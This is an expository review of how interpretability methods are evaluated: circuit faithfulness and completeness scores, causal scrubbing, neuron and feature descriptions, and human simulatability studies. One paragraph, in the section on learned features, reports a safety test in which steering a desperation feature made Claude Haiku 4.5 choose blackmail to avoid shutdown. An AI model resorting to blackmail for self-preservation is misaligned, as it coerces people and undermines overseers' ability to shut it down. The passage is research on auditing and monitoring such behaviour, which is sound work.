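GPT-2 small has this kind of redundancy. When Wang and colleagues ablated all the name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5% because eight other heads compensated. Only four of those eight had closely resembled name movers before the ablation. Wang and colleagues added all eight backup heads to the circuit before measuring it against their criteria.

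| Criterion | Result |
|---|---|
| Faithfulness | The circuit's logit difference was 0.46 below the model's 3.56, so it reached 87% of the model's performance |
| Completeness, with random subsets or whole groups of heads | The circuit and the model stayed close |
| Completeness, with a search for the worst subsets | The gap reached 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference |
| Minimality | Every head could change the result by at least 1% of the original |

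The two 87% figures match by coincidence, and one supports the circuit while the other counts against it. The search for bad subsets showed that the circuit and the model can behave very differently when certain heads are removed from both, so the circuit fails the completeness criterion, as Wang and colleagues concede. They also tested a simpler circuit that left out the backup heads and was about as faithful as the full one. Removing random subsets of heads was enough to show that the simpler circuit was incomplete, whereas the full circuit failed only under the search.

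Wang and colleagues' best evidence that the model uses the algorithm comes from a prediction. If the model rules out a name because it occurs twice, it should make more errors when both names are repeated. They inserted a sentence that mentioned Mary, the correct answer, a second time, and the model then preferred the wrong name 23% of the time instead of 0.7%. Inserting a sentence that repeated "John" instead reduced the error to 0.4%, so the extra text alone did not cause the errors. Wang and colleagues note that someone could have found such examples without the circuit. The result also supports only the claim that the model uses duplication, which many different sets of heads could detect.

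### The normalised scores now in use

Later studies usually rescale the results so that they can compare models and behaviours. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, use the following definitions, where m is the performance measure and ∅ stands for the model with every component ablated:

faithfulness = [m(circuit alone) − m(∅)] / [m(whole model) − m(∅)]

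completeness = [m(model without the circuit) − m(∅)] / [m(whole model) − m(∅)]

Suppose the whole model scores 4.0, the fully ablated model 0, the circuit alone 3.5, and the model without the circuit 0.4. Faithfulness is then 3.5/4.0 = 0.875, so the circuit reproduces 87.5% of the behaviour. Completeness is 0.4/4.0 = 0.10, so the rest of the model reproduces 10% of it. A perfect circuit scores 1 on faithfulness and 0 on completeness, so a lower completeness score is better, despite the name.

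Faithfulness can exceed 1. Wang and colleagues found heads that lower the model's preference for the correct name, and a circuit that leaves out such heads can outperform the model it is supposed to explain. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) therefore caps the score at 1 before averaging over circuits of different sizes. The cap prevents overperformance from raising the average, but it also hides which circuits outperformed the model.

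The normalised completeness score is weaker than the original criterion because it removes the whole circuit at once. Suppose the redundant heads A and B both send their results through a third head, D. A circuit of A and D scores 4.0 alone, and removing it leaves 0 because B also depends on D. The circuit therefore gets the perfect scores of 1 and 0 although it omits B. The subset test would catch the omission, because ablating only A in both the circuit and the model would reduce the circuit's score to 0 and leave the model's at 4.0.

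Removing a large enough part of a network nearly always damages it, so a good completeness score needs to be compared with the scores of random circuits. In the vision-transformer study, random circuits of learned features scored 78.1% on one minus completeness, where higher is better, and the best method scored 99.6%. The gap in faithfulness was much larger, with 30.2% for random circuits and 94.1% for the best method. Both scores depend only on the final output, so the study also tests the connections within the circuit. It switches off the circuit's features in one layer and measures how much the circuit's features in later layers weaken. They weakened by 54.5% on average, compared with 35.6% for random circuits.

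### Causal scrubbing

Ablation can show that a head matters, but not what information it carries. Causal scrubbing tests a claim about the information itself:

1. State the hypothesis precisely, including which parts of the model matter and which feature of the input each part depends on.
2. For every part that supposedly doesn't matter, substitute its signal from a randomly chosen input.
3. For every part that does matter, substitute its signal from a different input that has the same relevant feature.
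4. Measure the behaviour again. If the hypothesis is right, it should survive.

Wang and colleagues had run a similar test on a few heads. They suspected that the heads that detect a repeated name pass on its position in the sentence rather than the name itself. When they substituted signals from sentences with other names in the same positions, the logit difference hardly changed. When they substituted signals from sentences with a different arrangement of names, it fell nearly as far as when they disabled the next group of heads in the chain. Causal scrubbing applies this kind of test to the whole explanation at once.

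That means the method takes a lot of computation. One head's signal may reach the output by several routes, and a hypothesis may treat those routes differently, so researchers have to rewrite the network with every path from input to output kept separate. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) explain in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* that the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers, which often makes the method impractical, and they left it out of their experiments.

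A hypothesis can also pass the test without explaining anything. The hypothesis that every detail of the input matters to every component permits no substitutions, so it passes automatically. Among hypotheses that pass, those that allow many substitutions are informative.

### Testing a circuit statistically

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned the criteria into statistical tests that don't require a search through subsets:

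- **Equivalence.** On random inputs, the circuit and the whole model should each outscore the other about half the time.
- **Independence.** Once the circuit is gone, the scores of what remains should be statistically unrelated to the scores of the whole model.
- **Minimality.** Removing any edge of the circuit should matter more than removing an irrelevant edge. To find out how much an irrelevant edge matters, the researchers add random paths to the circuit and then remove one of the new edges.

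The tests covered six circuits. A compiler had built two of them into small transformers, so their mechanisms were known. Researchers had found the other four in trained language models.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled circuits | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction (continuing a pattern seen earlier in the text) | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring (naming the next argument in a Python function's description) | Fail | Fail | Pass |
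| Indirect object (choosing the right name) | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-than (completing "from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a later year) | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The compiled circuits show that a correct circuit can pass. The other circuits' failures are less serious than the table suggests, because the equivalence test counts how often a circuit beats the model and ignores by how much. If the model scored 4.0 on every input and the circuit scored 3.9, the circuit would fail despite being nearly perfect. A circuit that scored 8.0 on half the inputs and 0 on the rest would pass because it beat the model half the time. Shi and colleagues call these tests idealised and add more lenient ones that check whether a circuit is more faithful than random circuits. They conclude that the discovered circuits are far from random but could be much better. In two of the discovered circuits, removing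 20% of the edges had little effect on how well they approximated the model.

The minimality test removes one edge at a time, so if A and B are redundant and the circuit correctly includes both, the test will tend to mark their edges as unnecessary. A circuit can therefore fail the test because it includes the backup heads it needs to be complete. The subset version avoids this problem, but the one-edge test takes less compute because it doesn't search over subsets.

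### Why the ablation method changes the score

All of these tests depend on how researchers ablate. Miller and colleagues list six choices.

| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Level of detail | Layers, heads and MLPs, single neurons, or learned features |
| What to ablate | A component's whole output, a single edge, or a path from input to output |
| Replacement value | Zero, an average, random noise, or the signal from another input |
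| Positions | Every token, or only some |
| Direction | Damage a run on the normal input, or repair a run on an altered one |
| Set | The circuit, or everything outside it |

They compared seven well-known studies, including the one on indirect objects, and no two had made the same choices. In their experiments, the faithfulness of published circuits was highly sensitive to changes in these choices.

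The sensitivity arises because Wang and colleagues described their circuit as a set of connections between heads but tested it by ablating whole heads. A head inside the circuit could therefore still send its signal along connections outside it. Ablating individual connections (edges) instead blocks those routes, so it is a harder test of the same claim.

The choice of which signals to replace also matters. Researchers can run the model on an altered sentence and restore the circuit's normal signals, but those signals can then reach the output through components outside the circuit. If researchers instead run the model on the normal sentence and replace everything outside the circuit with signals from the altered one, information about the normal sentence can flow only through the circuit. In both experiments, they compare the circuit's output with the whole model's, and they may report either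 result as "faithfulness".

Changing the replacement value can change the task. In Wang and colleagues' original sentences, one name always occurs twice. They averaged over sentences with three different names instead, because an average over the originals would have preserved the information that a name was repeated, and the circuit would not have had to detect it. Miller and colleagues conclude that the task a circuit has to perform "depends on the ablation used to test it". They don't recommend one correct ablation, but they ask researchers to be clear about what a circuit is supposed to do. A faithfulness score is hard to interpret unless the ablation method is reported, just as a deletion score is hard to interpret without the fill colour.

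### Several circuits for one behaviour

Even with a fixed ablation, a high score might not single out one mechanism. Méloux and colleagues examined this in 2025 by training networks on logical functions, using networks small enough that they could list every possible explanation. According to *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026), Méloux and colleagues found several circuits that made no errors, several interpretations of the same circuit, and several algorithms that matched the same network. The number of valid explanations grew dramatically with the size of the network.

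Bayat Makou and colleagues looked for the same problem in five language models from the Pythia family, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The models had to continue a random sequence that had appeared earlier, so that "A B C D … A B C" should be followed by D. The researchers kept this task fixed and varied how common the words were. To find circuits they used ACDC, an algorithm that tests edges one at a time and removes those that barely affect the output. They used three sets of examples for each of four word-frequency ranges and a mixed control, which gave 15 circuits per model and 75 in total.

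The circuits were good by the usual criteria. In the four larger models, each circuit reproduced at least 80% of the model's accuracy. Removing the circuit left at most one correct answer in 225. Every circuit also beat 100 random ones with the same number of edges.

But the circuits differed greatly in structure. In the largest model, two circuits found with different words from the same frequency range shared on average only 38.5% of their combined edges, barely more than the 36.6% shared by two circuits from different ranges. The edges that seemed specific to one range improved performance on the other ranges almost as much as on that range. A core of edges that appeared under most conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance in every model with more than 70 million parameters. Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that the algorithm selects from a set of circuits that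 differ in structure but do the same job.

To check whether their tests could miss a real difference, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue, and confirmed by ablation that the rules used different components. The same tests detected that difference. In the largest Pythia model, however, circuits found with common words were right only 71.7% of the time on rarer words, while circuits found with rarer words were right 92.1% of the time on common ones. They attribute this to size, since the circuits for rarer words contain more edges. So the circuits may share a mechanism, but one circuit is not always a good substitute for another.

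They also compared testing edges with testing components. The component test is more permissive because a component with even one edge in the circuit keeps all its outgoing connections. This raised the circuits' apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected edges. A researcher who tested only components would see accurate circuits and might never notice how much the edges mattered.

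A related problem is that a circuit can match an earlier human analysis and pass other checks while containing hundreds of unnecessary edges. Khadka trained a program to prune GPT-2 small to a circuit. For simple logic puzzles, it first returned a circuit with 1,175 edges that contained all five heads named in an earlier study. The model failed without this circuit, and a random circuit of the same size didn't work. After a little extra training on the puzzles, the program found a circuit with 290 edges that was more faithful (0.920 compared with 0.826).

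Two different circuits can both be useful for finding some set of components that produces the behaviour, but one extraction isn't enough to identify the mechanism. Bayat Makou and colleagues suggest repeating the search and keeping the edges that most runs select, which raised accuracy by about five points in their experiments.

### When the score favours the worse circuit

Researchers who have several candidate circuits need a score to pick the best one. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, tested whether faithfulness works as that score. They compared pairs of circuits of the same size, because a larger circuit would preserve more of the model's behavior.

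Their faithfulness score was the KL divergence between the next-token probabilities of the model and the circuit on 100 prompts. KL divergence measures how far apart two probability distributions are and is 0 when they match. Then, on 100 new prompts, they recorded how often the circuit gave the same answer as the model, even when the model was wrong. For the greater-than task, they instead counted how often the year the circuit gave was later than the starting year. A pair of circuits is misranked if the one with the better faithfulness score did worse on the new prompts.

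Four search algorithms found the circuits, using four language-model tasks with published circuits. The algorithms were ACDC; EAP, which estimates the effect of each edge from gradients; EAP-IG, which does so with integrated gradients; and Edge-SP, which trains a mask that selects edges. The table shows the results when signals from other prompts replaced everything outside the circuit.

| Algorithm | Misranked pairs | Average loss in misranked pairs |
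|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% | 1.82 points |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% | 1.10 points |
| ACDC | 20.6% | 0.87 points |
| Edge-SP | 13.2% | 1.96 points |

Misranking also occurred in artificial models with a built-in circuit, at rates between 2.5% and 16.2%, and some worse circuits scored higher than the built-in one. The results were far worse with zeros as replacement values. Geng and colleagues made variants of the published greater-than circuit by swapping some of its edges for others. Among these variants, faithfulness misranked 53.4% of the pairs, and the favoured circuit was on average 25.5 points worse.

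The losses in the table are small. With 100 test prompts, one point is a single prompt, so some of the reversals are probably noise or near ties. When two circuits differ by one answer in a hundred, it hardly matters in practice which one is chosen.

The circuit that matches more of the model's answers may not be the better one. Suppose the model gives "Mary" a probability of 0.51 and "John" 0.49, while circuit A gives 0.49 and 0.51 and circuit B gives 0.95 and 0.05. Circuit A's KL divergence from the model is 0.0008, against 0.80 for circuit B, but only B gives the model's answer. Geng and colleagues would count this in B's favor, although A describes the model's near-even split much better. They acknowledge that KL divergence and answer matching can disagree for this reason, and ask how large the losses are in practice. On the docstring task, even the published circuit matched the model's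 answers only 34% of the time, so most comparisons on that task are between poor circuits.

Measuring behaviour has the same limitation as the score it is supposed to judge, because a circuit can't run without something in place of the rest of the model. Geng and colleagues therefore also measured behaviour with signals from other prompts as the replacement. Their result shows that two reasonable tests of a circuit often disagree, but not that either test identifies the true mechanism.

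They attribute the disagreement to replacing the signals outside a circuit, which changes what the components inside it receive and disrupts some circuits more than others. To test this, they restored some of the normal signals in 100 misranked pairs of circuits, making up to 50 random attempts per pair. In 96 cases, a restoration corrected the ranking, and the correction held on new prompts. In 60 cases, restoring about 5% of the groups of connections was enough. This is good evidence that the replaced signals influence which circuit looks better. But every pair began with the wrong ranking, so the experiment can't show how often the same treatment would reverse a correct one.

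### Circuits made of learned features

Newer circuits often consist of learned features, such as the latents of sparse autoencoders, instead of attention heads. In 2025, Ameisen and colleagues used such features to draw attribution graphs, which trace how features influence each other and the output on a single prompt. They built a replacement model that substitutes features for the original units and treats the remaining non-linear steps as linear.

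Arora and colleagues describe a replacement model that is meant to be locally faithful, which means that it matches the original on one specific input. This is a much narrower claim than Wang and colleagues made for their circuit, which covered a whole family of sentences. The match is also partly built in, because features never rebuild the original signals exactly and the method can add error terms that supply whatever is missing. With those terms included, agreement between the two outputs on that prompt is weak evidence that the features capture the computation. Better evidence comes from changing a feature in the original model and checking whether the effects match the graph.

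Arora and colleagues studied subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. They ranked individual MLP neurons using a linearised replacement model, then ran their final tests by ablating neurons in the original model. About 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness. Circuits of learned features reached the same quality at about the same size. Two circuits built from entirely different units can therefore both account for one behaviour, and these scores alone aren't enough to determine which units are the right ones.

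Arora and colleagues prefer neurons to features because neurons are part of the original model and leave no error term. In their comparison, they followed earlier practice and let the error term enter a feature circuit as an ordinary node whenever its attribution was high enough. Some of a feature circuit's faithfulness can therefore come from a node that nobody can interpret.

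## Do written descriptions of neurons and features say what those parts do?

People can understand a circuit only if they know what its parts do, so researchers attach a short description, such as "fires on legal language", to each neuron or learned feature. A neuron is a single unit in one of the model's MLPs. It produces one number per token, called its activation, and "fires" when that number is far from zero. Large models have millions of neurons, so language models now write most of the descriptions, and other language models grade them.

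### How a description gets its score

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI developed the best-known version of this procedure in 2023 and applied it to the 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, a larger version of GPT-2 small.

1. Show a language model several passages in which the neuron fires strongly, along with the activation for each token, and ask for a short description.
2. Give a second model, the simulator, the description and some passages without their activations. The simulator guesses the activation for every token.
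3. Correlate the guesses with the real activations. The correlation is the description's score.

Detection is a test that takes less compute. A judge model reads the description and a set of texts, then predicts which texts the neuron fires on. Heap and colleagues used this type of test and found that descriptions score almost as well on random networks as on trained ones.

Both tests depend heavily on which texts the researchers choose. In the invented example below, the activation is for the last word of each text, and the simulator is given only the description "fires on legal language".

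| Text | Real activation | Simulator's guess |
|---|---|---|
| the plaintiff alleges | 10 | 10 |
| the defendant denies | 9 | 10 |
| critics claim | 5 | 0 |
| my sister insists | 4 | 0 |
| the lease shall terminate | 0 | 10 |
| pursuant to section 4 | 0 | 10 |
| it rained on Friday | 0 | 0 |
| add two eggs | 0 | 0 |

Suppose the researchers score the description on only the two strongest activations and two random texts (the first two rows and the last two). The correlation is 0.997, and a judge would sort all four texts correctly. On all eight texts, the correlation drops to 0.32 and the judge sorts only four correctly, which is chance level. The neuron fires when someone asserts or denies something. Its strongest activations happened to come from court documents, so the description fits those and fails elsewhere.

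Bills and colleagues found a similar gap. When they scored descriptions on a mix of strongly activating and random passages, 1.7% of the neurons had one that scored above 0.7. On random passages alone, about 0.2% did.

Huang and colleagues tested the same GPT-2 XL descriptions more strictly in 2023. They read each description as a claim that the neuron fires on every text that matches it and on no others. Precision is the share of matching texts that activate the neuron, and recall is the share of texts that activate the neuron that also match the description. In the example, both are 0.5, because the neuron fires on two of the four legal texts, and two of the four texts that activate it are legal. Huang and colleagues also intervened on the neurons to test whether they carried the described concept to the model's output. Even the highest-scoring descriptions had high error rates, and the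 neurons had little or no effect of the kind described. An effect can also be weak because other parts of the model do the same job, but then the description still overstates what this one neuron does.

### Firing on something and causing something

The intervention tests a different claim than the simulator and the judge do. A neuron multiplies its activation by a fixed list of numbers and adds the result to the model's running total. The activation depends on the text so far, while the fixed list determines how the neuron affects later components and the output. The neuron in the example might make "that" more likely as the next word, since "that" often follows "alleges", "denies", "claim" and "insists". If so, switching the neuron off would not stop the model from writing contracts, though the model might use "that" less often.

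Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a neuron in the language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that adds "John" to the output both for a question about the password cracker John the Ripper and for one about the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description of when this neuron activates doesn't mention John. The neuron seems to have two unrelated functions if judged by the texts that activate it, but only one if judged by its output. Shone and Dunlap estimate that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

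The same gap appears with learned features. In one of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), the researchers asked a model for the colour of grass. Two active features both seemed to be about green, judging by the texts that activate them most and the words they directly promote. The researchers then tested them by steering, which means raising or lowering a feature's activation while the model runs. Suppressing one feature changed the answer from "Green" to "Red", while suppressing the other did nothing. The second feature connected mainly to later features about colour codes in computer programs. When the researchers asked for the code for green instead, suppressing this second feature changed the answer from 00FF00 to 0000FF, which is blue.

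The researchers then checked whether connections to later features help to predict which feature will steer a model. They collected ten groups of three to five similar-looking features, where only one in each group changed the answer to a given prompt. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the features in each group from most to least likely to be that one. The score is

(predicted rank of the right feature − 1) / (number of features in the group − 1)

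so 0 is perfect and random ranking averages 0.5.

| Information about each feature | Average score (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Texts that activate it most | 0.457 |
| Those texts, and the words it promotes | 0.446 |
| Those texts, and the later features it connects to | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

The top row matters most for written descriptions, because most of them come from this information. Using it was barely better than guessing. The groups were chosen to be hard, with members that looked alike, so the result doesn't show that activating texts are this uninformative for an average feature. Connections helped, but ten groups is a small sample, and Anthropic asks readers to treat the findings like preliminary experiments that a colleague shares at a lab meeting.

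In one application to safety testing, the researchers found several features related to desperation and tested them in a scenario where Claude Haiku 4.5 could use blackmail to avoid a shutdown. Only one was connected to features about acting on desperation rather than talking about it. Raising that feature made the model choose blackmail, while raising any of the others did not. An auditor who relied on descriptions of the texts that activate each feature could have monitored the wrong one.

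### Can SHAP scores predict the effect of steering?

Attribution scores are supposed to measure influence, so they might be a better guide to effects than a description. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, tested this on GPT-2 small and a sparse autoencoder with 32,768 features, using sentences from film reviews.

They first trained a probe to predict from the features whether a sentence is positive, and computed SHAP scores for each feature's contribution to the probe's output. Then, for each of 116 features that were active often enough and that the probe used, they steered the language model by raising the feature's activation and measured how much this changed the model's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word. If SHAP scores reflect how features affect the language model, features with large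 scores should have large effects, and the sign of the score should match the direction of the change. They tested this with two kinds of probe, using a rank correlation between scores and effects.

| Scores compared with steering | Size of the effect | Direction of the effect |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP, linear probe | 0.256 | −0.054 |
| SHAP, small neural network as probe | 0.279 | −0.157 |
| Weights of the linear probe, without SHAP | 0.096 | 0.410 |

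SHAP was modestly informative about which features had large effects, but neither correlation for the direction of those effects was statistically distinguishable from zero. Even the result for size is fragile, since none of the correlations stayed significant when Xie and Al-Moubayed repeated the test on random samples of 20 features and corrected for the number of tests. On the neural-network probe, SHAP, Integrated Gradients and gradient times input agreed fairly well with each other (0.42 to 0.80) but poorly with the effects of steering. Agreement between attribution methods is therefore weak evidence that any of them is right.

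The failure on direction has a simpler explanation than it may seem. For a linear probe, a feature's average SHAP score is

weight × (average activation in the test sentences − average activation in the reference sentences)

Both sets of sentences come from the same collection, so the difference in brackets is close to zero and can have either sign by chance. Suppose a feature has a weight of 0.5, so it pushes toward "positive", and its average activation is 0.20 in the test sentences. The SHAP score is −0.01 if the average in the 100 reference sentences is 0.22, and +0.01 if it is 0.18. The weight alone has the correct sign both times, which fits its much better result in the last row.

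Xie and Al-Moubayed likewise found that averaging scores destroys information about direction. They compared scores for individual sentences with the effect of switching features off in those sentences. Counting only active features, the correlation for direction with the linear probe was 0.144, which is still low but better than the −0.311 for the averaged scores. The SHAP scores also describe the probe, while steering changes the language model, so a score could be faithful to the probe and still be wrong about GPT-2. The study covers one layer of one small model, and it mainly shows that researchers can't infer the effects of steering from a probe's attributions.

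Choosing neurons by what they add to the output, as well as by what makes them fire, seems to work better. Neurons chosen this way in Shone and Dunlap's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026) steered open models about as well as trained methods did. They detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity searches, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

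### Do 90% of neurons have one main job?

Researchers turned from neurons to learned features partly because neurons seemed impossible to describe. One neuron in an early image model fired for both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Neurons that respond to unrelated things like this are called polysemantic. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with fewer neurons than concepts to represent uses the same neuron for several unrelated concepts.

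On 15 October 2026, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argued that this explanation was mostly wrong. He worked on the 2023 scoring project and is now at the interpretability company Goodfire. He thinks a neuron usually starts by detecting one concept and then comes to detect related ones. For example, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself". He thinks the cat-and-car neuron detects V shapes.

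His main figures come from preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B. In these figures, a neuron's positive and negative activations count as separate poles. He estimates that about 90% of poles have a single main job, though many of these also respond to a few closely related things. Another 7% or so do two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained.

The audits tested whether one meaning covers the contexts in which a pole fires. Cammarata warns that the answer depends on how weak an activation can be and still count, and on what counts as one meaning. A neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, which an auditor could treat as offshoots or as separate meanings. The auditing tool also made errors. Because it looked only at the text before each activation, it recorded unrelated meanings where the Titanic neuron was detecting that "boat"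 came next. Cammarata says he didn't want to reduce everything to a single score, but early readers of the essay wanted a rough number.

The essay compares the 90% with the 1.7% from 2023, and critics objected to the comparison. The newsletter writer thezvi, who considers the essay an important contribution, points out that this was not "an apples-to-apples jump", since almost everything about the measurement changed.

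| | 2023 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-2 XL | Qwen3-32B |
| Unit | Neuron | Neuron pole |
| Question | Can a simulator predict the activations from the description? | Does the pole have one main job? |
| Share that passed | 1.7% | About 90% |

According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, Cammarata re-examined GPT-2 XL with modern tools and judged that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons have one main meaning. The network is the same as in 2023, so the rise from 1.7% to 70% must come from better tools, a more lenient question or both. Scoring the new descriptions with the 2023 method would show how much each contributed.

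IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* reports that Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks the essay defines a neuron with a single meaning too loosely and that several of its examples still look polysemantic. A person who looks long enough for a common theme will often find one. Checking the theme on new inputs guards against this. The V-shape idea does fairly well on this test, since the neuron also fires for fox faces and V-shaped flames, which the label "cats and cars" would not have predicted.

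### Scoring the new descriptions

Goodfire followed the essay with scored descriptions, though for a different model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, had AI agents run experiments on each neuron and write a description, which they tested in three ways:

- **Detection.** A judge model used the description to predict whether the neuron would fire on a passage and was right 95% of the time against random text. This is an easy comparison, as the legal-language example shows. Texts that nearly match the description would be harder.
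- **Simulation.** They replaced the neuron's strong activations with values predicted from the description. This undid 73% of the restorable damage that switching the neuron off had caused. If switching it off did 10 units of restorable damage, the simulated values would leave 2.7.
- **Input synthesis.** A model used the description to write texts that made the neuron fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. This shows that the description captures something that drives the neuron, but not that it covers everything else that does.

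Simulation is the most demanding of the three tests because it measures effects on the model. But it still tests only whether the description predicts the neuron's activation. The simulated activation passes through the neuron's own fixed output weights, which produce the effect whether or not the description mentions it, so a description of the "John" neuron could do well on this test without including the word "John".

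Tigges and colleagues concentrate on strong activations because the model depends on them most. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of activations in the parts they tested raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. In a reply titled *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need for each token to keep the increase in error within the same 2.9%. The share of neurons needed falls as models grow, from 37.9% in the smallest Gemma 3 model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest needs about twenty times as many neurons per token as the smallest, so anyone explaining a single output has more descriptions to combine.

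Nanda also worries about these combinations. Even if people can understand some of what each neuron does, he doubts that they can guarantee a complete picture, because neurons may do something together that no single description mentions. In another reply, *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks which texts Goodfire used and suggests trying nonsense, patterns the model must learn from the prompt, and attempts to bypass its safety training. testingthewaters also proposes checking whether any given explanation predicts the model's behaviour better than just reading the prompt.

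## Does an explanation help someone predict what the model will do?

The check that testingthewaters proposed, whether an explanation predicts a model's behaviour better than the prompt does, would work for any kind of explanation. People who understand a model should be able to predict its output for an input they have never seen, and researchers call a model simulatable if they can. One usual test is Doshi-Velez and Kim's forward simulation, where people predict the output for a new input. The other is a counterfactual simulation, where people are given an edited input instead of having to think of the edit themselves.

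### Accuracy and gain

A person can predict most of a good model's outputs without an explanation by working out the correct answers. Suppose a classifier labels X-rays "pneumonia" or "healthy" and relies on the hospital's stamp. In a hypothetical study, one group of volunteers sees example X-rays with the classifier's labels, and another group also sees heat maps that mark the stamp. Both groups then predict the classifier's labels for 100 new X-rays, without heat maps.

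| Test X-rays | Correct, no maps in training | Correct, maps in training | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier is right on 90 | 86 | 94 | 8 points |
| Classifier is right on 50 | 52 | 90 | 38 points |

Volunteers predicted the classifier's answer 94% of the time with the maps and 86% of the time without them, so the maps added only 8 percentage points. Ordinary X-rays also leave little room for a gain. The classifier is right on 90% of them, so a volunteer who diagnoses every patient correctly scores 90% while ignoring the classifier. The same volunteer scores only 50% when the classifier is wrong on half of the images. Careful studies therefore use tests in which the model is wrong about half the time.

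### Experiments with people

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, took both precautions. They recruited 32 undergraduates and collected 2,166 predictions about two models. One model judged whether a sentence from a film review was positive, and the other judged from personal details whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. The forward test had four steps:

1. Study 16 inputs with their correct labels and the model's outputs.
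2. Predict the outputs for 16 or 32 new inputs.
3. Study the same 16 inputs again, now with explanations.
4. Predict the outputs for the same new inputs again.

In the counterfactual test, participants predicted the model's outputs for edited inputs, then predicted them again with explanations of its outputs for the original inputs. Besides LIME and Anchors, Hase and Bansal tested prototypes (the most similar known example), decision boundaries (a series of edits that flips the output) and a combination of all four methods. The table shows the gains in percentage points.

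| Explanation | Film reviews | Income | Forward | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 1.0 | 11.3 | 5.7 | 5.3 |
| Anchors | 1.7 | 5.0 | 0.9 | 5.7 |
| Prototypes | 3.7 | 1.7 | −2.6 | 9.5 |
| Decision boundaries | −1.9 | 5.3 | −0.9 | 2.5 |
| All combined | 3.8 | 0.3 | −2.1 | 7.4 |

The film and income columns pool both tests, and the other two columns pool both models. Only the gains of 11.3 and 9.5 were statistically significant. The table has 20 comparisons, so a 5% threshold would produce about one significant result by chance even if no explanation worked. The margins of error were around 10 points either way, so the other methods could still have produced moderate gains.

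One failure involved the positive review "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events." The Anchors explanation was the single word "bittersweet". The edited version replaced that word with "teary" and made other changes, and the model's output became negative. The explanation may have been accurate for sentences that contain "bittersweet", but it didn't help predict the output for a sentence without that word. After seeing the various explanations of this review, only 7 of 13 participants predicted the change.

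Participants also rated from 1 to 7 how well each explanation showed the model's reasons. Hase and Bansal found no evidence that higher ratings were associated with better predictions. The combined explanations were among the best rated, scoring 5.1 on the income data, but they barely improved predictions there.

### When people can see the whole formula

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) gave some people a perfectly faithful explanation, the model's own formula. Their four experiments had 3,800 participants, who estimated apartment prices with help from a linear model. The 1,250 people in the first experiment saw no model or one of four versions, which used two or eight features and either showed or hid the weights. For any given apartment, all four versions predicted the same price, so only the presentation differed.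 Participants who had a model guessed its prediction for each apartment, then saw the prediction and estimated the price themselves.

People who saw the two-feature formula predicted the model's behavior best. In an analysis the researchers added later, people who saw the eight-feature formula did worst, even though it was as complete as the two-feature one.

Predicting the model's output more accurately did not help people use the model better. Participants with the two-feature formula followed the model's good predictions no more closely than others. People who could see the weights were also less likely to correct the model when it overpriced apartments with more bathrooms than bedrooms. This difference nearly disappeared when the researchers pointed out the unusual layouts, which suggests that the formula had distracted people from the apartment itself.

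### Useful heat maps and faithful heat maps

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, tested heat maps with 1,150 people. They assigned each person to a single condition, because people who predict first without explanations and then with them may improve through practice. In each of three rounds, participants studied five images with the classifier's labels and then predicted its labels for seven new images. Some participants saw heat maps while studying, but nobody saw them while predicting.

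The usefulness score divides the accuracy of people who had the maps by the accuracy of people who didn't, then combines the ratios from all the rounds. A score of 1 means the maps made no difference. After the first round, people who learned to predict a husky-or-wolf classifier's answers with GradCAM maps were right 77.6% of the time, and those without maps were right 55.7% of the time, a ratio of 1.39.

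| Heat map | Husky or wolf | Two families of leaves | Kit fox or red fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradients | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| GradCAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| Gradient times input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Eye-catching regions, computed without the classifier | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

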